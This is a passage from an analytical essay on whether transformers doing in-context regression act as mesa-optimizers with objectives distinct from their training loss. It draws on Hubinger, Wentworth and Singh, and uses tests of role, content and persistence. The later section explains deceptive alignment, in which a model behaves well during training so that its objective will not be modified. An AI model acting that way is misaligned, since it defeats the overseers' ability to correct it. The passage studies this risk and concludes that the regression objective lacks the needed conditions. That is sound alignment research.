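Pseudo-alignment is also more likely when the training data can't distinguish between two objectives, a problem called unidentifiability. Hubinger and colleagues argue that each objective the data can't distinguish from the right one is another way to be pseudo-aligned, so most models that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. This is unlikely in noisy Gaussian regression, because every other penalty raises the training loss. It is more likely with the pairing of tokens, because "the next token" and "this input's output" were the same thing in every training sequence.

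### Whether there is a base objective off the training data

All of this assumes that we can say what the base objective favors on prompts unlike those in training. Wentworth, in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, gives a reason to doubt it. The argument uses the term *outer alignment* for the problem of choosing a base objective that matches what people want. It goes as follows:

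1. Training selects a policy by its expected reward on the training distribution, so the objective consists of a reward formula together with that distribution.
2. Suppose the selected policy behaves badly after deployment.
3. If it had the highest possible expected reward in training, then the objective gave top marks to a bad policy, which is a failure of outer alignment.
4. If it did not, then the training process failed to optimize fully.

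On this view, a mesa-optimizer is a problem in its own right only if it exploits imperfections in the training process. In Wentworth's example of evolution, birth control didn't exist in the ancestral environment, so wanting it didn't lower anyone's reproductive fitness there and didn't conflict with evolution's objective. The mismatch is between fitness in the ancestral environment and fitness in the modern one.

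This would change the conclusion about most of the regression results. A model that keeps its old penalty on noisier prompts has not departed from its base objective, which covered only the old noise level. The ridge-like models trained on many fixed tasks are different, because their loss on those tasks stayed above the minimum. Their optimization was imperfect, and they do better on new tasks as a result, but nobody has shown that they exploit anything.

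In the comments on that post, Hubinger replies that the expectation in his definition of outer alignment runs over all data, not only the training data. The base objective is then the reward formula itself, and a policy can depart from it in situations that never occurred in training. Another commenter objects that deployment always differs from training in some way, so Wentworth's definition would count practically every failure as an outer alignment failure. This commenter would call a failure an inner alignment problem only if the model is a mesa-optimizer that deliberately chose the bad behavior to further its goals. If the model didn't choose the behavior for that reason and the training reward wouldn't have favored it, the commenter would call it a robustness failure.

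In an update, Wentworth attributes much of the dispute to terminology and treats generalization error as a separate problem. He still holds that a system is aligned if it has outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization, whether or not it contains an inner optimizer.

Hubinger's reply works better for the maze than for regression. In a maze with a blue door, the reward for reaching a door is clear, and the agent can see the door. In regression, the squared error $(\hat y-y_q)^2$ is just as clear once someone knows $y_q$, but the prompt doesn't contain $y_q$. The best prediction depends on where the prompt came from. For the readings 4, 5, 5 and 6, the best estimate is 4 if the noise has variance 1 and 1 if it has variance 16. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether a model that answers 4 has made a mistake.

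So we have to specify a distribution of new prompts before we apply the persistence test, just as we had to specify which tasks the base objective covers when the training tasks were limited. The comparison is then well defined. Wentworth could still call the resulting failures outer failures, but that wouldn't change the model's predictions.

We can use a reward that nobody gave during training to classify a model's failures. Such a reward can't have influenced the model, but the classification doesn't have to describe causes. Similarly, we can ask how well the model serves a purpose on new prompts even though those prompts played no part in shaping it.

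### A loss that points to the prompt

A regression model stores a procedure for fitting whatever examples it receives, not the hidden vector. Hubinger and colleagues describe something similar, which they call corrigible alignment, as a route to robust alignment. A model may acquire information about the base objective and have an objective that *points to* that information, instead of internalizing the base objective.

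One suggested advantage of a model that points to information in its environment is a shorter description. Such a model doesn't have to contain the entire base objective, because it can infer parts of it each time it runs. This fits regression well, since the trained weights would have to be enormous to contain a solution for every possible hidden vector, but a rule such as "fit the examples in the prompt" is short.

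However, the prompt provides information about the task, not about how the prediction will be scored. For example, four noisy readings don't show whether underestimates are penalized more than overestimates. The scoring rule comes from training, to the extent that the model reflects one at all. In-context regression therefore depends on both the prompt, which supplies the task information, and the trained weights, which determine how the model uses that information to make a prediction.

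This also explains why reading from the prompt doesn't guarantee alignment. A pointer can pick out the wrong target, as when models treated every token's successor as that token's target. A model can also rely too little on what it reads, as some language models do when the prompt's labels are swapped. In both cases, the prompt contains the information the experimenter wanted the model to use, but the trained weights determine how the model uses it.

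Hubinger and colleagues add that pointing seems to require a model of the base objective. There is no evidence that small regression transformers represent being scored. If "pointing" means what it means in the 2019 paper, the in-context loss is at best a much simpler analogue of it.

### Differences that help the base objective

Many of the differences between $J$ and the training loss exist because they lower the training loss. One might therefore say they aren't real differences in aim, just as a project's budget isn't a separate goal.

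In reinforcement learning, a designer can give an agent one reward function and judge the agent by another standard. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) call a reward function optimal if an agent that learns from it achieves the highest expected fitness over a set of environments. Fitness is the standard by which the designer, or evolution, ultimately judges the agent.

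In one of their experiments, an agent lives in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one at each step when it isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't add to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it's thirsty. The agent learns by trial and error over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, and the locations of food and water change from one lifetime to the next.

Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 reward functions that assigned values to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Many led to higher fitness than the best reward based only on fitness, and all of these penalized thirst while the agent was hungry. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, and a penalty of 0.04 gave the best results. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time but produced low fitness, because they made relief from thirst too rewarding.

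The best reward function differs from fitness in content, and it plays the role of an objective because the agent learns from it. It also leads to higher fitness than using fitness itself as the reward would, probably because a hungry agent that has just drunk gets some sign of progress before it reaches the food. More generally, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, describe earlier work as showing that designers of limited agents can benefit from giving them different goals from their own. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, similarly describe well-chosen rewards as a way to lessen the effects of limited computational resources.

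Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about proxies that arise on their own during training. People care directly about food and pain. If they cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. The child doesn't need to do this calculation because evolution has already produced a direct aversion to pain.

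The in-context loss also requires less computation. Computing $B$ directly means averaging over every hidden vector consistent with the examples, while $J$ can be computed from just the examples and a penalty learned during training.

So a difference can make an objective distinct even if it helps the base objective. The maze agent, too, preferred red because that preference helped it in training. It matters more whether the difference remains after it stops helping. Even then, it may be harmless. Suppose that thirst no longer prevented the grid agent from eating. The best reward function gives 1.0 for being fed and thirsty and 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, so the agent could collect the highest reward by staying at the food, which would also maximize its fitness. Its objective would still differ from fitness, but the difference would do no harm in that environment.

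The regression penalty can do damage on tasks with large hidden weights, but the damage is limited to inaccurate predictions.

### Objectives without consequences

That limit is the basis of another objection. In forum discussions of von Oswald and colleagues' first paper, some readers accepted that the models run an internal optimization but doubted that this has much to do with the original worry. Mesa-optimizers seem dangerous mainly because a system with a goal in the world may seek power or resources to achieve it. If the function it optimizes doesn't depend on how the system's outputs affect the world, much of that reasoning doesn't apply.

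$J$ is a function of this harmless sort. It measures how well a vector fits some numbers, plus the vector's length. It has no term for what anyone does with the prediction, so lowering $J$ never requires influencing the world outside the prompt.

Other readers replied that the 2019 definition doesn't require an optimizer to have goals about consequences. If it did, ordinary gradient descent wouldn't count as an optimizer either, since it only lowers a loss. These readers are right about the definition, but they don't address the worry about relevance, because Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world.

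The most serious danger that "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training only so that training won't change its objective. According to the paper, this can happen only if the model's objective extends across parameter updates, the model understands that training selects it for a certain objective, and it expects the threat of modification to end. Minimizing $J$ involves none of these. The model starts a new minimization for each prompt, and a better fit on one prompt doesn't improve the fit on the next.

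Consequences work better as a test of danger than as a fourth test of distinctness. The maze agent's preference for red is a distinct objective even if the maze is a toy. But a learned penalty that passed all three tests of distinctness would still be weak evidence about systems that plan. Leike's bandit policy is somewhat more relevant to such systems, because it compares actions by their consequences.

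### The tests applied to each part

In the table below, an objective differs in "content" if, on some prompts, its best candidate is not the one with the lowest squared error on the true outputs. "Persistence" refers to whether trained models competently follow their own criterion on those prompts.

| Part of the in-context objective | Role | Content | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Yes. They determine which errors count. | Yes, on prompts where the next token isn't the intended target. | Partly. Models fitted the unwanted pairs about as well as least squares would, but the training loss would score those pairs too. |
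| Error measure | Probably in deep networks. In a single linear layer, squared error and dot-product similarity can describe the same step. | In theory, yes, if the noise has a different shape than in training. | Unknown. The prediction for optimal networks lacks a direct test in trained ones. |
| Regularizer | Yes, if all of $J$ counts as the criterion. A defender can call it a belief instead. | Yes, if the noise or the spread of the hidden weights changes and the penalty doesn't. | Yes in one case: a model that trained without noise mostly kept its zero penalty on noisy prompts. This also fits a mistaken belief. |
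| Preconditioner | Unclear. It can belong to the search or to the objective. | Only if it belongs to the objective. | No clear case. A single linear layer can't do better, and deeper networks lack a test that separates inability from a different aim. |
| Finite-task prior | Yes, if the network compares the stored tasks. It then limits the candidates to mixtures of them. | Yes, on tasks outside the training set. | Yes in behavior: models that trained on few tasks did very well on those and badly on new ones. This also fits a mistaken belief. |
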